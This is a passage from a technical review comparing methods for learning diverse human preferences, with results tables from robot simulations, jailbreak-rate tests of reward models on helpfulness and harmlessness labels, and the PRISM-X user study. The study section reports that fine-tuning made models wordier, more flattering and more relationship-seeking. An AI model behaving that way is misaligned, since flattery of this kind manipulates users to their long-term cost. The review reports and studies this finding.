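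Kalra and colleagues report collapse in experiments with simulated robots too, but they describe a different fault, in which the encoder's output stops being a valid number and training breaks down. Using fewer labelled pairs per user often helped.

### When selection beats a compromise

Even a good method will sometimes pick the wrong policy, and whether that risk is worth taking depends on the alternative. In the example with four replies, each user gets a satisfaction of 1 from their favourite reply, 0 from the other group's favourite and $c$ from the mixed reply. If the system finds the right policy with probability $q$, users get an average of

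$$q\times 1+(1-q)\times 0=q$$

while a single policy that always gives the mixed reply provides $c$. The pair of policies is therefore better only if $q$ is greater than $c$.

The table combines this with the earlier calculation for two equal groups whose answers are 80% reliable. The last column is based on the assumptions that $c$ is 0.6 and that answering a question is as bad for a user as missing one fully satisfying reply.

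| Informative answers | Accuracy, and highest $c$ it can beat | Random pairs needed on average | Later replies needed to repay the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 90% | 15 | 11 |
| 5 | 94% | 25 | 15 |
| 7 | 97% | 35 | 20 |

If people like the compromise only half as much as their favourite, one well-chosen question is enough to make two policies worthwhile. If they like it almost as much as their favourite, even seven answers bring little benefit, and someone who uses the system only a few times would be better off not being asked any questions. Picking pairs at random requires five times as many questions.

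A developer can also keep the mixed policy in the set and use it until there is enough evidence to switch. Suppose $c$ is 0.9. After one warm answer, the chance that the user wants warmth is 80%, so the mixed reply is still the better choice. After two warm answers, the chance is 94%, and the system should switch to the warm policy. If the two answers conflict, or the user skips the questions, the system should stay with the mixed policy rather than choose another at random.

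Average accuracy can hide a bad result for a small group. If 85% of users want warmth, a system that chooses between the warm and blunt policies can be right 85% of the time by ignoring everyone's first answer and always choosing the warm policy. That beats a compromise that scores 0.6 with everyone, but the other 15% of users get 0 instead of 0.6. To ensure that neither group loses, the developer has to check that $q$ exceeds $c$ in each group separately. This is difficult with anonymous data, because nobody knows which users belong to the smaller group.

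## What do tests with simulated groups show?

Researchers who simulate annotators write a reward function for each group and use it to generate that group's labels. They train policies on the labels without group identities, then score the policies with the true reward functions. They can therefore measure exactly how well a policy serves each group, which they couldn't do with anonymous data from real people. But they also choose how much the groups disagree and about what, and those choices largely determine how badly a single policy does.

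### One disagreement at a time

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues first tested POPL on a problem where each output is a number between 0 and 1. There are two groups of equal size. Both value a number below 0.8 at the number itself, so 0.5 is worth 0.5. If the number is 0.8 or higher, the first group values it at twice the number and the second values it at 0. The best output is therefore 1 for the first group and just under 0.8 for the second.

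The team used POPL to learn a set of 100 reward functions from anonymous labels, and compared it with a set learned by the Bayesian method B-REx. They then used a small sample of each group's preferences to choose a function for that group from each set. POPL's set contained a good match for each group, but B-REx's contained one only for the group that likes high numbers. Its best function for the other group failed to rank the numbers below 0.8 above the rest.

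A posterior over a single reward function was unlikely to cover both groups, but which group B-REx favoured is surprising. If the compared numbers cover the range evenly and nobody makes mistakes, a number just under 0.8 wins 90% of its comparisons and the number 1 wins only 55%, so a pooled fit should favour the group that B-REx missed. Noisy labels can reverse this order, because they give more weight to the strong preference for high numbers. Which group B-REx favours probably depends on such details of the set-up.

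In the next test, an agent must cross a small grid world to a goal as fast as it can, through either a top or a bottom door. Each of two groups prefers a different door. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compared POPL with contrastive preference learning (CPL), which trains a policy on preferences between action sequences without a reward model, much as DPO does for text. Each CPL run yields one policy, so they ran it 500 times from the same pretrained network, training only the final layer. They gave both methods about the same computing time, then picked the ten best policies for each group. POPL produced policies for both doors, but one group had no suitable policy among the 500 from CPL.

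All 500 runs minimise the same loss on the same pooled labels, so they are likely to produce similar policies. Repeated CPL also produces a set, as B-REx does. These tests therefore show that a set needs a better source of variety than repeated training, but they don't measure how much better a set performs than the best single policy.

The team's tests on Metaworld, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button, address that question more directly. One group wants speed, and its reward falls with every time step before the arm finishes. The other wants safety, and its reward falls when the joints move fast. Each group's reward includes both penalties but weights its own 100 times as heavily as the other group's. Over ten runs, the best POPL policy for each group tended to score higher than the best one from repeated CPL. POPL's best compromise, the single policy that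 did best across both groups, also tended to be better. In one button-pressing run that the team examined closely, some POPL policies served one group extremely well and others were good for both.

A developer could deploy such a compromise to everyone, so this result partly favours a single policy. The team did not train a policy to serve both groups, for example by the max-min method, so the gain from choosing between policies remains unclear. They also report results for the policy in each set that works best for each group, which tests what the set contains more than whether a new user could find the right policy in it.

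None of these tests can show POPL's main weakness, its tendency to combine preferences from different groups, because the groups in each test disagree about only one thing: high numbers, the choice of door, or speed versus safety.

### One policy that adapts to its user

VPL infers a user's tastes from a few answers and passes them to one shared policy as input. Poddar and colleagues tested it on four simulated control tasks.

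| Task | What each user wants | Kinds of user |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | The robot goes to the user's preferred goal | 2, then 10 |
| Table-top arm | The arm puts a box in the user's preferred place | 2 |
| Placing a bowl | The robot puts the bowl in the best of five places, by the user's own ranking | 5, then 100 |
| Tidying a kitchen | The robot sorts objects by material or by function | 2 |

The other methods were an ordinary reward model, both versions of distributional preference learning, and an "oracle" that receives the user's true reward. In the maze, the ordinary model averaged the two goals and its policy went to the wrong place. In the table-top task, the methods that couldn't identify the user chose a place at random. Most users in the bowl task ranked the desk first, so the ordinary model favoured the desk for everyone.

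Averaged over five training runs, VPL succeeded more often than these methods in all four tasks, and it came close to the oracle in the maze. It also outperformed them with ten goals and with 100 users.

Much of this lead follows from the design, because the ordinary model and distributional preference learning don't use the new user's answers. If ten goals are equally popular, a policy with one fixed destination can satisfy at most 10% of users. Five places for a bowl can be ranked in 120 ways, and each place comes first in 24 of them, so if 100 users all have different rankings, no place can be the favourite of more than 24 users. The comparison with the oracle is more informative because it measures how much VPL loses by having to infer what the user wants.

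That loss depended on which questions users were asked. In the tidying task, users agreed about where some objects belonged, so their answers about those objects could not be used to identify their type. VPL became more accurate as it asked more questions, since it was then more likely to include a useful one.

The bowl and tidying tasks also test only part of what a robot has to learn. The robot picks the place with the highest predicted reward and uses a ready-made routine to carry the object there, so a correct prediction of the user's favourite leads directly to the right behaviour. The link between prediction and behaviour is much weaker when a policy has to learn its own movements.

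### Accurate predictions and failed policies

Kalra and colleagues tested P3L, which builds each user's reward from directions shared across users, and measured both prediction and behaviour. Every simulated user wants one thing. On a highway, one user wants speed, another wants to stay in the right-hand lane, and a third wants to avoid collisions. Four users each want a robot arm to reach a different target. Five users of a humanoid robot each care about one of forward speed, sideways speed, left elbow movement, right elbow movement and saving energy. In a kitchen, each user wants a robot to open the microwave, move the kettle, flip the light switch or turn on a burner, and the team tried versions with two, three and four of these users.

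The first table gives the percentage of held-out preferences that each method predicted correctly, averaged over users and five runs. P3L appears twice, once without the annotators' identities and once with them. VPL always had the identities.

| Task | Single reward model | VPL | P3L, anonymous | P3L, identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 70.2 | 66.7 | 78.7 | 84.9 |
| Reaching | 54.7 | 52.0 | 93.5 | 93.0 |
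| Humanoid | 76.3 | 74.9 | 77.9 | 88.3 |
| Kitchen, two tasks | 50.0 | 50.4 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
| Kitchen, three tasks | 53.2 | 51.4 | 82.7 | 84.1 |
| Kitchen, four tasks | 55.3 | 51.7 | 72.2 | 78.4 |

The second table shows how well the policies trained on these rewards performed. The kitchen figures are the percentage of trials in which the robot did what the user wanted. The other figures are average true rewards. Higher is better, and the scale differs between tasks.

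| Task | Single reward model | VPL | P3L, anonymous | P3L, identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 4.3 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| Reaching | 16.7 | 20.4 | 28.6 | 31.7 |
| Humanoid | −48.4 | −46.2 | −38.8 | −10.5 |
| Kitchen, two tasks | 27.4% | 36.3% | 33.4% | 83.4% |
| Kitchen, three tasks | 18.1% | 13.4% | 24.3% | 79.9% |
| Kitchen, four tasks | 0.0% | 10.3% | 4.6% | 66.1% |

The single reward model's accuracy in the two-task kitchen was exactly 50% in every run. This almost certainly means that the two users disagreed about every test pair, in which case any single reward model would be right for one user and wrong for the other each time, and couldn't do better than 50%. VPL also averaged about 50% there, but its accuracy for each user varied by about 39 points between runs. When it did well for one user it did badly for the other, so it hadn't learned to tell them apart.

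P3L predicted preferences better than both, but accurate predictions often didn't lead to good behaviour. In the four-task kitchen, anonymous P3L predicted 72% of preferences, yet its policies did what the user wanted in only 4.6% of trials. With identities, P3L predicted only slightly more preferences, 78%, but succeeded in 66% of trials. VPL predicted barely better than chance but succeeded more often than anonymous P3L, only because its policy sometimes opened the microwave.

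In the three-task kitchen, anonymous P3L predicted the preferences of both the microwave user and the light-switch user with 84% accuracy, but its policies opened the microwave in 70% of trials and never flipped the switch.

In a preference test, a method only has to pick the better of two recorded trajectories, and a misleading clue may be enough for that. For example, if the robot's arm is usually high when it flips the switch, a reward for a high arm would predict the user's choices quite well. A policy trained on that reward could hold the arm up and ignore the switch. P3L also gives one score to a whole trajectory, so the policy gets little guidance about which movements earned it. Identities may help because they shape P3L's embedding, so its scores depend more on what the users care about.

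Rescaling VPL's rewards improved its policy in the maze without changing each user's ranking of positions, which also shows that a policy can improve while the predicted preferences stay the same.

The training algorithm also matters. Kalra and colleagues trained VPL's highway policy on its learned rewards in two ways. Learning from recorded driving gave an average reward of 8.4, the best of any method, while learning by trial and error in the simulator gave the 4.4 in the table. In the reaching task, trial and error did better, with 20.4 compared with 16.1 for recorded data.

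Personalisation can leave a user worse off than a pooled reward. The highway user who wants to avoid collisions loses 1 point for every time step the car spends in a collision, and each trial lasts 30 steps. This user averaged −6.3 with the single reward model, −11.0 with P3L and identities, and −20.5 with anonymous P3L, although both versions of P3L predicted the user's preferences better. A score of −20.5 means a collision in about two-thirds of the steps. Kalra and colleagues suspect that the recorded trajectories contained too few examples of careful driving.

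### How far to trust the averages

The published results vary widely, but most of the variation in policy performance comes from differences between users. With identities, P3L's average of 66% in the four-task kitchen has a standard deviation of 23 points because success ranged from 38% for the burner to almost 100% for the light switch. For the humanoid, the average of −10.5 has a standard deviation of 169 because the user who wants to save energy scores about −350 and everyone else scores above zero.

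These spreads don't measure how much the averages would change if the team repeated the training. Some results suggest the averages could change a lot. In the three-task kitchen, VPL opened the microwave in exactly 40% of trials, which is what we would see if two of the five runs always succeeded and three always failed.

VPL performed nearly as well as the oracle in its inventors' maze test, but predicted preferences at close to chance in Kalra and colleagues' reaching and kitchen tests. The two teams used different tasks and amounts of data, so VPL's poor results there may reflect the conditions it needs as much as its quality relative to P3L.

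The single reward model's failure in the kitchen is not good evidence against a shared policy either. A robot with enough time could open the microwave and then move the kettle, which would count as a success for both users. The robot trained on the pooled reward didn't learn to do this, but the experiment didn't include a policy trained to do every task.

P3L also trains a new policy for every user instead of choosing from a finished set. Kalra and colleagues report that P3L took between 7 and 14 seconds to learn the humanoid rewards, compared with about five hours for VPL. Those times exclude the policy training that follows, which took 10 million simulated steps for each humanoid policy. The results therefore show what personalised rewards can achieve, but not how well a system would do by choosing from existing policies.

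### Users missing from the training data

A new user may belong to none of the groups in the training data. To test this case, Kalra and colleagues left out one user at a time in the highway and reaching tasks, trained on the rest, and then adapted to the missing user with 30 answers.

| Task and measure | VPL | P3L, anonymous | P3L, identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, preferences predicted | 42.7% | 78.0% | 81.3% |
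| Highway, average reward | −5.3 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| Reaching, preferences predicted | 42.3% | 94.3% | 100.0% |
| Reaching, average reward | 19.6 | 22.7 | 32.6 |

P3L clearly did better than VPL on average, but results again varied widely between users. In the reaching task, VPL predicted all of one missing user's test preferences and none of another's. On the highway, anonymous P3L earned an average reward of 30 for the user who prefers the right-hand lane and −14 for the one who wants to avoid collisions. With only 10 test pairs per user on the highway and 15 in the reaching task, a single pair changes a user's accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points.

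Accurate prediction did not guarantee good behaviour here either. Anonymous P3L predicted all the test preferences of one missing user in the reaching task, but its policy earned 15.1, less than VPL's 17.5. P3L with identities earned 35.0 for the same user.

The reaching task may also have made adaptation unusually easy. Some of its targets lie in opposite directions, and P3L keeps both ends of every direction it learns. Wanting the left target is nearly the reverse of wanting the right one, so P3L may adapt easily to a user who wants the left target even if nobody in the training data did. It would be much harder to adapt to a person who cares about something that does not vary across the recorded trajectories.

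### Users who want a mixture

Real users rarely care about only one thing. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 users who each give different weights to three qualities of a robot's movement. For two of the four simulated robots, the qualities were stable posture, steady direction and the right speed. For the other two, they were stable posture, a regular gait and saving energy.

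The team also preferred a small, finished set of policies for a practical reason. Powered exoskeletons for medical use are regulated devices in the United States, and their makers have to validate the software and analyse its risks. This would be much easier for a few policies than for a new policy per customer.

The PREC method uses expectation maximisation to sort users into two, three or five groups, and trains one policy for each group. Each user labels 50 or 100 short clips of movement as good or bad. To keep a small group's reward model from relying on very few labels, every user's labels also count towards the other groups' reward models, at 5% of their normal weight.

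Kim and colleagues compared PREC with one policy trained on the pooled labels, a separate policy for each user, VPL and two other methods. When the labels had no errors, sets of three and five policies had the highest average satisfaction, the highest satisfaction among the worst-off 30% of users, and the highest geometric mean for all four robots. The advantage largely remained when noise changed 16% or 28% of the labels.

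This is better evidence for a small set of policies than the tests in which each user wants one thing, because the users' preferences overlap and the policies are ready in advance. It also shows why more personalisation isn't always better. A separate reward model for each user learns from only 50 or 100 labels, while a group's reward model can use everyone's labels.

Even so, some users remained badly served. For the four-legged robot, satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over sets of two, three and five policies, was 0.47 for all users but only 0.17 for the worst-off 30%. On one of the two-legged robots, the 5% weight substantially raised the worst-off users' satisfaction, from 0.36 to 0.48.

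PREC had two advantages that many developers would lack. Its data identified which labels came from the same user, and it assigned users to policies with the same 50 or 100 labels used for training, so it never had to assign a new user after only a few questions. The labels were also more informative than comparisons, which show only which of two movements a user prefers. A simulated user called a clip good if its satisfaction exceeded 0.5, so each label showed whether that user found the movement acceptable.

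## What do tests with language models and human judgements show?

Most tests with language models evaluate only the reward model. Researchers check how often its scores favour the response that a real or simulated person chose, but they do not train a policy on those scores. In the control tasks, better predictions often failed to produce better behaviour, and the same may be true of language models. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) cites a benchmark study by Rezk and colleagues that compared how well reward models predicted individual users' preferences with how well the resulting policies performed. The rank correlations were only 0.08 to 0.31. Some teams do train policies, but very few ask people to try them. Chakraborty and colleagues, for example, trained policies in their max-min work but used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators.

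### Two standards in one dataset

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested POPL on Anthropic's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. The two standards conflict most on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. Such an answer does what the user asked, so it is often better than a refusal by the helpfulness standard.

The team gave each reward model pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, one harmful and one safe. The jailbreak rate is the percentage of prompts for which the harmful response gets the higher score. Helpfulness accuracy is the percentage of ordinary test pairs for which the response that annotators judged more helpful gets the higher score. Random scores would give 50% on both measures.

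All the reward models were versions of Llama-2-7B. POPL and B-REx each produced a set of reward functions that differed only in the final layer, and the default score was the average over the set. The "cautious" versions instead used the 10th percentile for POPL and B-REx and the 1st percentile for distributional preference learning.

| Reward model | Labels used | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
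|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, normal | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Distributional, normal, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Distributional, categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |
| B-REx | Both | 28.3% | 67.5% |
| B-REx, cautious | Both | 27.8% | 50.4% |
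| POPL | Both | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| POPL, cautious | Both | 15.0% | 65.7% |

POPL's jailbreak rate is 7.5 points lower than that of the single model trained on both kinds of label, and its helpfulness accuracy is 2.1 points lower. This is a good trade, because using the harmlessness model on a random 35% of prompts and the combined model on the rest would give the same jailbreak rate but reduce helpfulness accuracy to about 62%.

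However, this improvement is not evidence for using a set. The default POPL score averages 100 reward functions that share every layer except the last, which is linear, so the average is in effect a single reward model with averaged last-layer weights. The result suggests that lexicase selection can fit a better single model to conflicting labels than the usual loss does.

The variety in the set matters only for the cautious score, which lowers the jailbreak rate by another 2.6 points. Caution helps categorical distributional learning much more, lowering its jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy, though its cautious score also uses a more extreme percentile. The results are reported without margins of error, so the gap between 13.4% and POPL's 15.0% may be due to chance. For B-REx, caution barely changes the jailbreak rate and reduces helpfulness accuracy to the level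 of random guessing. This would be expected if B-REx's spread reflects doubt about a single reward function and has little to do with the conflict between the two standards.

POPL can also adapt an existing reward model of this size in under an hour on one graphics processor, whereas distributional learning requires training a new one. But the "groups" in this test are two labelling instructions, and few developers would want to let users pick the policy that ignores harm. The team also didn't select a reward function for anyone or train a policy, so the test measures how well a reward model could screen out harmful answers.

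### Matching the votes of several annotators

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues tested whether a small set of reward models can be pairwise calibrated, meaning that for each pair of responses, the share of models that score one response higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. They found four datasets with the several judgements per pair that this test needs. For each dataset, they trained eight reward models in stages, starting from Llama-3-8B.

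| Dataset | Source of the labels | Pairs | Average labels per pair | Average share in the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Two crowdworkers and two experts | 9,413 | 4 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | Three to five skilled annotators | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | Ten reward models | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| Reddit TL;DR | People comparing summaries | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

The PersonalLLM labels involve no people. Its ten "annotators" are reward models that other developers trained for different purposes.

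On held-out prompts, sets of two to four reward models had lower calibration error than any single deterministic reward model could achieve. The gains faded at around six models, which fits the theory that small sets are enough.

To see where the limit on a single model comes from, suppose that a share $p$ of annotators prefer the first response. A deterministic reward model puts one response above the other, so it predicts a share of either 1 or 0. Its squared error is $(1-p)^2$ in the first case and $p^2$ in the second. The best it can do is side with the majority on every pair, which gives an average error of

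$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\{p^2,(1-p)^2\}\right]$$

This floor favors the single model in one respect, because it assumes the model picks the majority choice in the same votes used to score it. No trained model could do that on new prompts.

The floor does not apply to a single model that outputs probabilities. An ordinary reward model gives a probability for each pair through the Bradley–Terry formula, and if it gave 73% for a pair that splits 73 to 27, its error on that pair would be zero. Even a model that ignores the responses and always predicts an even split can beat the floor. If the majority's share on a pair is $m$, this model's error is $(m-\tfrac12)^2$, and

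$$(1-m)^2-\left(m-\tfrac12\right)^2=\tfrac34-m$$

So always predicting 50% beats the floor whenever the average majority is smaller than 75%. It would beat the floor by 0.12 on MultiPref and 0.01 on HelpSteer2, but miss it by 0.01 on PersonalLLM and 0.09 on Reddit TL;DR. Two equally weighted reward models that disagree on every pair also always predict 50%, so a set could beat the floor on MultiPref without containing any information about people's preferences.

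The vote shares are a reason for caution about the first two datasets. If annotators voted by coin toss, the average majority would be 69% with four annotators and 75% with three. MultiPref's 63% is below the figure for four, and HelpSteer2's 74% is about the figure for three. A systematic difference between crowdworkers and experts could explain the MultiPref result, because it would produce many two-to-two splits. The Reddit result is the most convincing of the four, because the labels come from people who agree much more often than chance and an uninformative set would fail the test.

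A fairer comparison would score a single reward model by its probabilities. This can change the result, as in the four-reply example, where two equal groups disagree on five of the six pairs and agree on the sixth.

| Predictor | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Best single deterministic model | 0.208 |
| Always 50% | 0.042 |
| Single Bradley–Terry model, scored by its probabilities | 0.022 |
| One deterministic model per group | 0 |

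The set is still the best, but most of its apparent advantage over a single reward model comes from treating that model as deterministic, which ignores its uncertainty. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues have a reason for doing this. A policy trained hard on one reward function almost always gives the higher-scoring response, whatever probability the reward model assigned to that response being preferred. The floor therefore describes a single policy under strong optimisation better than it describes a single reward model.

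The team also checked whether the members of each set differ from one another. They generated 100 responses to each of 50 prompts and compared how the reward models ranked them. The rankings differed least on Reddit TL;DR, the smallest dataset and the only one about summaries. To avoid the compute needed to train policies, the team looked at the response each reward model ranked first. When the prompt asked whether the Bible is based on facts, the top responses from the first five reward models were all cautious and neutral, and differed mainly in emphasis and length. For a question about the most difficult sport, the first and fifth reward models ranked the same response first. The team chose these prompts as illustrations, and the top responses vary more in style than in viewpoint.

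No users took part, and the labels didn't record who gave them, so the test doesn't show whether anyone would find a suitable policy in the set. A calibrated model can also get every group's preferences backwards. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size prefer option A 80% and 20% of the time. A model that swaps these rates still predicts the overall rate of 50% exactly.

### Simulated users with conflicting tastes

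Poddar and colleagues tested VPL, which infers a user's tastes from a few answers, on two language datasets with simulated users. In the first, Pets, two users rank four kinds of animal. They agree on the best and worst but disagree on the order of the middle two. The second uses UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses with separate scores for several qualities. Each simulated user always prefers the response with the higher score on one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. The team removed the pairs of responses on which all the users agreed.

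The table gives the percentage of preferences that each reward model predicted correctly.

| Test | Base model | Single reward model | Distributional learning | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | GPT-2 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 100 |
| Pets, disputed pairs only | GPT-2 | 63.3 | 70.6 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback, two users | GPT-2 | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 |
| UltraFeedback, two users | Llama-2-7B | 47.2 | 49.5 | 76.4 |
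| UltraFeedback, four users | GPT-2 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 |

VPL's advantage depends heavily on how many disputed pairs the test contains. If two equally common users disagree on a share $d$ of the pairs, a single reward model can be right at most $1-d/2$ of the time. With only disputed pairs, $d$ is 1 and the limit is 50%, so the single model's 49.8% on UltraFeedback is about as high as it can get. On Pets, VPL gains 37 points on the disputed pairs but only 5 when the test includes the pairs on which both users agree. The gain a developer should expect from VPL therefore depends on how often real users disagree, which can't be measured on a dataset that leaves out the pairs they agree on.

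The two-user results show that VPL can recover a preference that is lost when users' data are pooled, and that it tolerates some mistakes. When the team flipped a quarter of the answers used to identify a user, VPL still predicted better than the other methods. With half of them flipped, the answers contained no information about the user, and VPL did only as well as a single reward model. VPL also matched the single model on data without conflicting users.

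The result for four users is weaker, and Kim and Kim later found settings with four simulated types in which VPL's rewards did not depend on the user at all. The VPL team ran the Llama experiment only once. They note that they built their own datasets because large, realistic datasets of diverse users' opinions did not yet exist in 2024. They did not train language-model policies on the learned rewards.

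### Predicting what identified people prefer

PRISM comes closer to the data they wanted. Its 1,500 participants in 75 countries started conversations with language models and gave 68,371 ratings of the responses. The dataset links each rating to the participant who gave it, but it has only about 46 ratings and five conversations per participant.

Raj used PRISM to ask how much of the difference between people lies in how they use a rating scale. One person may rate nearly everything between 60 and 80, while another uses the whole range from 0 to 100. Raj first trained a single reward model on pooled preferences, using Qwen2.5-7B. It predicted 64% of the choices made by 278 people who were not in the training data. Raj then gave each rater $j$ a personal conversion from the shared reward $r$ to a predicted rating:

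$$s_j=\alpha_j\,r+\beta_j$$

The slope $\alpha_j$ shows how strongly the person's ratings respond to the reward, and $\beta_j$ is the person's baseline. Estimates from a few ratings are unreliable, so Raj moves each one towards the population average, and further when the person's data are noisier. For example, if people's true slopes have a variance of 1 and one person's estimate has an error variance of 3, the method moves that estimate three-quarters of the way to the average.

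Personal conversions reduced the typical error in predicted ratings for 1,394 raters from 25.5 to 23.3 points, or by 8.6%. But they did not help predict which response people preferred. Accuracy was 68.34% with either personal conversions or one conversion for everybody, because a conversion with a positive slope never changes the order of two responses. Most of the reduction in error came from the baselines, and some of it remained even when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they contained no information about the responses.

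Some apparent disagreement in ratings is only a difference in how generously people rate, and a developer can correct for it without a second policy. Demographic data would be a poor substitute for a person's own ratings for this correction. Of six traits Raj tested, only gender was clearly related to the conversions, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in baselines.

A personalised reward model helps in choosing between policies only if it changes the order of responses. Clustering annotators is one way to do that. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) trained one reward model on 21 identified annotators, then split them into two clusters and trained a model for each. The pooled model predicted 52.1% of held-out preferences, and the cluster models did almost no better, at 53.2% and 52.7%. All three are barely better than guessing, so the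 study is stronger evidence of how hard these preferences were to predict than of the value of clusters.

Many benchmarks for personalised reward models select the cases where personalisation is most likely to help. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses data from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models. It keeps only users with at least five preference pairs, prompts that a language model rates as suitable for personalisation, and pairs on which five automatic judges strongly disagree. This leaves 723 PRISM users and 131 (about 1%) of the 13,383 Chatbot Arena users. The filters are sensible for comparing personalisation methods, but a gain on such a benchmark doesn't measure how much an ordinary user would benefit.

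Another difficulty is that each person may provide little data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which trains reward models to adapt to new users, allows 50 labelled pairs per new user on Reddit summaries. On PRISM, it has to use all the available data because each person had so few conversations.

A newer dataset, Community Alignment, could support a better comparison of pooled, clustered and personalised models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India contributed a median of 26 conversations each, about five times as many as in PRISM. Annotators first judged responses to prompts that the researchers supplied, which makes it easier to compare different people's judgements, and then wrote their own prompts. According to Raj, the researchers also sampled the candidate responses to differ from one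 another. This matters because annotators can't reveal a difference in taste if every response has the same style.

### People who try the models themselves

The most direct evidence comes from Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, who invited PRISM participants back two years later to talk to models trained on their own earlier ratings. The 530 who took part came from 52 countries. Each compared four models without knowing which was which:

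- a generic Llama-3.1-8B model with no further training
- the same model after DPO on everyone's pooled preferences
- the same model with personalised fine-tuning
- a generic model with a description of the participant in its prompt

The personalised model works much like a continuous set of policies. It has a bank of shared components, and each user has a list of weights that says how to combine them. The result is a sequence of ten artificial tokens that the system puts in front of the user's prompt. Training adjusts the components, the users' weights and the language model together, by minimising the average of

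$$-\alpha\log\sigma(\Delta_u)-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\Delta_0)$$

Here $\Delta_u$ is DPO's implied reward for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one when the model is given user $u$'s tokens. $\Delta_0$ is the same difference with a generic set of tokens, which the system uses for users it doesn't know. $\alpha$ sets the balance between fitting individuals and fitting everyone.

It made little difference whether the prompted model received demographic details or a summary of the person's tastes that GPT-4o wrote from the earlier data, or whether its base model had 8 or 70 billion parameters.

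Participants talked to all four models side by side in four conversations: one about anything they liked, one about their values, one about something controversial and one about their emotional wellbeing. They picked the best opening response, continued the conversation for at least two minutes, then ranked and rated the models and said how much they would pay for each. The experiment produced 8,473 conversations and more than 67,000 judgements.

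People preferred both fine-tuned models to the generic and prompted models, even though prompting used 38 times as many tokens. But the personalised model was only marginally better than the one trained on pooled preferences, so most of the benefit of fine-tuning came from learning what PRISM participants liked in general. The smaller test with volunteers by Shenfeld and colleagues had no model trained on pooled preferences, so it could not separate this benefit from that of personalisation.

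The small difference may have several causes. Kirk and colleagues point out that pooled training can learn some personal preferences indirectly, because people with different tastes tend to ask different questions. A model can learn to answer religious questions the way the people who ask them prefer, without knowing anything about the user. The participants' earlier ratings were also few and two years old, and were of responses under 50 words from 2023 models. More data per person might produce a larger gain. The experiment also tested just one method of personalised fine-tuning, and a small average gain could include a large one for a few unusual users.

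Fine-tuning made the models wordier, more flattering and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Participants rewarded these traits in short conversations, but Kirk and colleagues worry about their long-term effects on users. Participants also preferred systems that ask for their judgements or preferences to systems that infer them from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. This is encouraging for methods that choose a policy by asking a few questions.

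Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the same overall order as the real ones. But they predicted individual judgements far less well than people's own consistency would allow, raised different topics and were more influenced by where a model appeared on the screen. This is a serious problem for research on personalisation, which is concerned with individual judgements. It applies, for example, to the tests on PRISM in which Shenfeld and colleagues used a language model to decide whether users would prefer the personalised answers. Such simulations may be good enough to show which method does better on average, but they are poor evidence that a particular person got the right policy.

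### One ranking of models or a representative list

Users already choose among policies when they pick a company's language model, and many consult a leaderboard first. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, fits a Bradley–Terry model to its users' votes and publishes one ranking. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) ask whether the models at the top of such a ranking represent users who want different things.

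In an example from Haghtalab and colleagues, 60% of users rank six models from A to F and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. The Bradley–Terry ranking runs from A to F, so its top three models are the three worst for 40% of users. Haghtalab and colleagues also construct a second population with the same pairwise votes, and therefore the same ranking, in which everyone's favourite is A, B or C.

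Their standard for a good list is local stability. A list of $k$ models is locally stable if, for every model outside it, at most $1/k$ of users prefer that model to all those on the list. The top three in the example are not locally stable, because 40% of users prefer F to all of them and the limit for a list of three is 33%. Replacing C with F would give every user their favourite.

The team's method builds a list of $k$ models in rounds, and each round focuses on users whom the earlier choices served badly. The number of comparisons it needs from each user grows roughly in proportion to $k$, so one anonymous vote per person is not enough. The proven guarantee is weak, because it allows up to about $16/k$ of users to prefer the same model outside the list, and so guarantees nothing for lists of 16 models or fewer. For a complete ranking, the guarantee is four times weaker.

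The method did much better than its guarantee in a simulation based on 20 leading models from LMArena. The method has to choose its own questions, so the team could not run it on the existing votes and instead simulated a group of users for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Each group's preferences were centred on the Bradley–Terry ranking for its category. When users stayed close to their group's ranking, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and the top five. With more variation within groups, it failed only for the top five, and with a great deal of variation it passed for every length of list. Both versions of the new method produced stable lists of every length.

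A single ranking left out a sizeable group in a few cases, and a representative list of the same length avoided this. The test compares lists of finished models and assumes that users will find the one that suits them. Its groups also represent kinds of task more than kinds of people. Someone who asks for both code and poetry would belong to two groups, and a system could often pick the right model from the prompt alone. Haghtalab and colleagues mention an existing leaderboard that does this by giving each model a different score for each prompt. Scoring models by prompt would not help two people who send the same prompt and want different answers.

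## When is one shared policy the better choice?

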